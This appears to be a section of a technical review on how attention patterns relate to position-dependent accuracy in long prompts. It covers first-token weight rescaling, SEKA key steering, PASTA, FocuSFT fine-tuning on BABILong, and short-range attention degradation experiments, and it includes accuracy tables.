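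Qiang and colleagues found that a token that attends strongly to the first token tends to receive more attention later, when the model produces its answer. Early tokens have few others to attend to, so they usually give the first token a larger share of their attention. The researchers think this contributes to the higher attention at the beginning of the prompt.

Researchers tested the idea on 200 prompts with ten documents each by changing how strongly particular documents attended to the first token. Lowering that weight for the first two documents reduced the attention they later received, and raising it for the fifth and sixth increased the attention those documents received. This is good evidence that the weight a document gives the first token affects how much attention the document later receives.

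They then used it to even out attention across 20 documents in Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B, Tulu-2-7B and Qwen1.5-7B. In the middle layers, they lowered the weight on the first token for documents that received a lot of attention and raised it for the others. Llama-2 gained the most.

| Llama-2-7B, correct answers (%) | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 38.6 | 28.5 | 31.9 | 32.1 | 40.2 |
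| Initial-token weights scaled | 41.7 | 33.0 | 35.1 | 35.8 | 44.1 |
| Gain | 3.1 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 3.9 |

The model improved by about the same amount at every position, so the U-shaped curve is about as deep as before. If the method had worked by moving attention from the ends to the middle, the ends should have gained less or lost. Vicuna lost 1.1 points at the first position and gained 2.5 at the tenth, which fits that expectation better, but its average rose by only 0.8 points. The averages for Tulu and Qwen rose by 0.9 and 0.5 points.

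The list of 50 pairs gives clearer support. Llama-2's accuracy fell from 79.6% to 71.6% for the first pair, but rose from 20.0% to 25.6% for the thirtieth and from 23.8% to 35.0% for the last. Weakening the bias towards early text shifted accuracy from the beginning to later positions. But Llama-2 had little bias towards late text on this task to start with, so the result concerns only the early side of the U-shaped accuracy curve.

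Qiang and colleagues did not rescale the attention weights after changing them, so the weights no longer summed to 1. When they did rescale them, accuracy on the documents was 25.4%, compared with 34.3% without rescaling. The benefit therefore depends on changing how much of the first token's value vector enters each token's state while leaving that token's other attention weights alone, which is different from moving the sink's spare attention to the documents.

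### Steering attention towards the middle

A more direct test is to raise attention to the middle passages and see whether the accuracy curve turns over. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, did this with a method called SEKA, which edits the keys of chosen tokens before the model computes its attention scores. In its simplest form the edit is

$$k' = k + g\,P k,$$

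where *g* sets the strength and *P* picks out the part of the key that lies along certain learned directions. To find these directions, the researchers paired a sentence with a question that it answers and then with one that it doesn't, and compared the sentence's keys. Boosting that part of a key makes the token look more relevant to any query that is sensitive to those directions. They edited only heads whose keys responded strongly to the change of question, most of them in the middle and later layers.

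They tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on prompts of 30 passages, one of which held the answer. When they edited roughly the fifth to the twenty-fifth passages, accuracy rose substantially in the middle and the U-shaped accuracy curve inverted. In the 8-billion-parameter model, editing about 41 to 48 of the 288 heads flattened the curve with little loss of accuracy at the ends.

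This is the strongest evidence that attention to the middle can limit accuracy there, because the researchers changed only the keys and the answers changed. It does not show that a lack of attention caused the original dip. Editing 21 of the 30 passages also gives the model a hint about where the answer is. The hint helps if the answer is in the fifteenth passage and hurts if it is in the first, because it favours the edited passages over the nine at the ends. Accuracy would probably rise in the middle and fall at the ends whatever caused the U.

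Editing all 30 passages in the same experiment is more informative because it gives no such hint. This sometimes deepened the U-shaped curve slightly, with most of the gains at the beginning and end. If the model missed information in middle passages only because tokens outside the passages, such as the first token, took too much attention, making every passage draw more attention should have helped the middle most. The result fits a position factor that multiplies relevance, since the same boost in relevance then adds more where the factor is already high.

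In the same study, PASTA, an earlier method that multiplies the attention weights of chosen tokens after the softmax, mostly gave lower accuracy than the unmodified model, whether it was applied to the middle passages or to all of them. More attention to the right region is therefore not enough to improve accuracy. It also seems to matter which heads supply that attention and whether they still distinguish between passages.

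### Training for focus

Pei and colleagues changed fine-tuning instead of the finished model. FocuSFT, their method for Qwen2.5-7B, uses the two-way attention among prompt tokens described earlier and adds temporary weights for each example. It trains these weights for two steps, then discards them after updating the model's main weights. This moved attention from the sink to the content of the prompt.

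The researchers measured accuracy on BABILong, a set of questions about facts hidden in long stories. They trained versions with each change alone and with both.

| Fine-tuning method | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.2 | 62.6 | 47.4 | 33.2 |
| Two-way attention only | 65.4 | 57.6 | 46.0 | 33.0 |
| Temporary weights only | 82.4 | 72.6 | 56.6 | 39.0 |
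| Both (FocuSFT) | 84.4 | 72.8 | 57.6 | 42.8 |

The temporary weights, which work with an ordinary causal mask, account for most of the gain. Two-way attention lowered accuracy when used alone, although the researchers regard it as the part that removes the cause of the sink. They attribute the drop to the model training with two-way attention but answering with the causal mask. They published attention measurements only for ordinary fine-tuning and the full method, so it is unclear whether the temporary weights alone also reduced the sink.

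The gains also came mostly from questions that combine facts. On stories of 4,000 tokens, FocuSFT improved accuracy by 26 points on questions that needed two facts and by 6 points on those that needed one. At 16,000 tokens, accuracy fell from 57% to 52% on single-fact questions, which are the closest to the test that Liu and colleagues designed. Pei and colleagues did not report accuracy by position. The results show that a training method can improve both attention to content and long-text accuracy, but they don't show that the change in attention caused the gain in accuracy, and they provide almost no evidence about the middle of the prompt.

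### More attention without better answers

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested over short distances whether the attention pattern causes models to miss information, and found little evidence that it does. The average attention weight on a token 50 places back was 90% lower than on one five places back in GPT-2, and 79% lower in OPT-1.3B.

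Adding a constant to the attention scores of function words and punctuation in every head raised the attention these tokens received by 16% to 24%, measured five tokens back. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or Llama-3.2-1B, there were early signs of harm in Llama-3.2-3B, and gains and losses roughly cancelled in OPT-1.3B. In a separate test, the models had to pick the right invented name from four. How fast a model's attention fell with distance did not predict how well the model did on this test.

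The experiment is a good reason not to treat average attention as a measure of what a model uses. But it is weak evidence about documents in the middle of a prompt, because the models were small, the distances were under 100 tokens and the favoured words did not contain the answers. Li, Niu and colleagues instead raised attention to whole passages, one of which held the answer, and did so only in heads that respond to relevance.
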